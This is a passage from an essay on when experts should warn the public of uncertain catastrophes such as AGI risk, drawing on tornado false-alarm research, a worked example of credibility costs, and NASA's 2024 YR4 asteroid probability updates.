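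Tornado warnings provide good evidence that false alarms can be deadly. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared parts of the United States with different rates of false tornado warnings. Where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, the expected number of deaths from a tornado was 12% to 29% higher, presumably because fewer people took shelter. Forecasters still kept issuing warnings, even though about three-quarters of them were false alarms at the time.

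The worked example can also include the harm a false alarm does to the experts' credibility, f. If p is 5%, a warning has a 95% chance of being a false alarm. Leaving out the race, the researchers should warn people only if 5 is greater than 3 + 0.95f, which means f must be less than about 2.1. An expert who thinks the public will forgive one mistake but not five could therefore be right to save the warning for later. Waiting is harder with AGI than with tornadoes, because nobody knows whether there will be a better time to warn people.

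The size of f depends on what the experts say. Someone who announces that AI will kill everyone by 2028 will look foolish if it doesn't. If Ruth says there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and none happens, she was not necessarily wrong, just as a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain is not necessarily wrong when the day stays dry. She can also say what evidence would lower her estimate, and lower it if that evidence appears.

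Astronomers already do this with real asteroids. In February 2025, NASA announced that 2024 YR4, an asteroid big enough to destroy a city, had a 3.1% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Within a week, new observations reduced the chance to almost nothing, and NASA announced that too. The asteroid will miss, but NASA had nothing to retract because it had only reported a probability.
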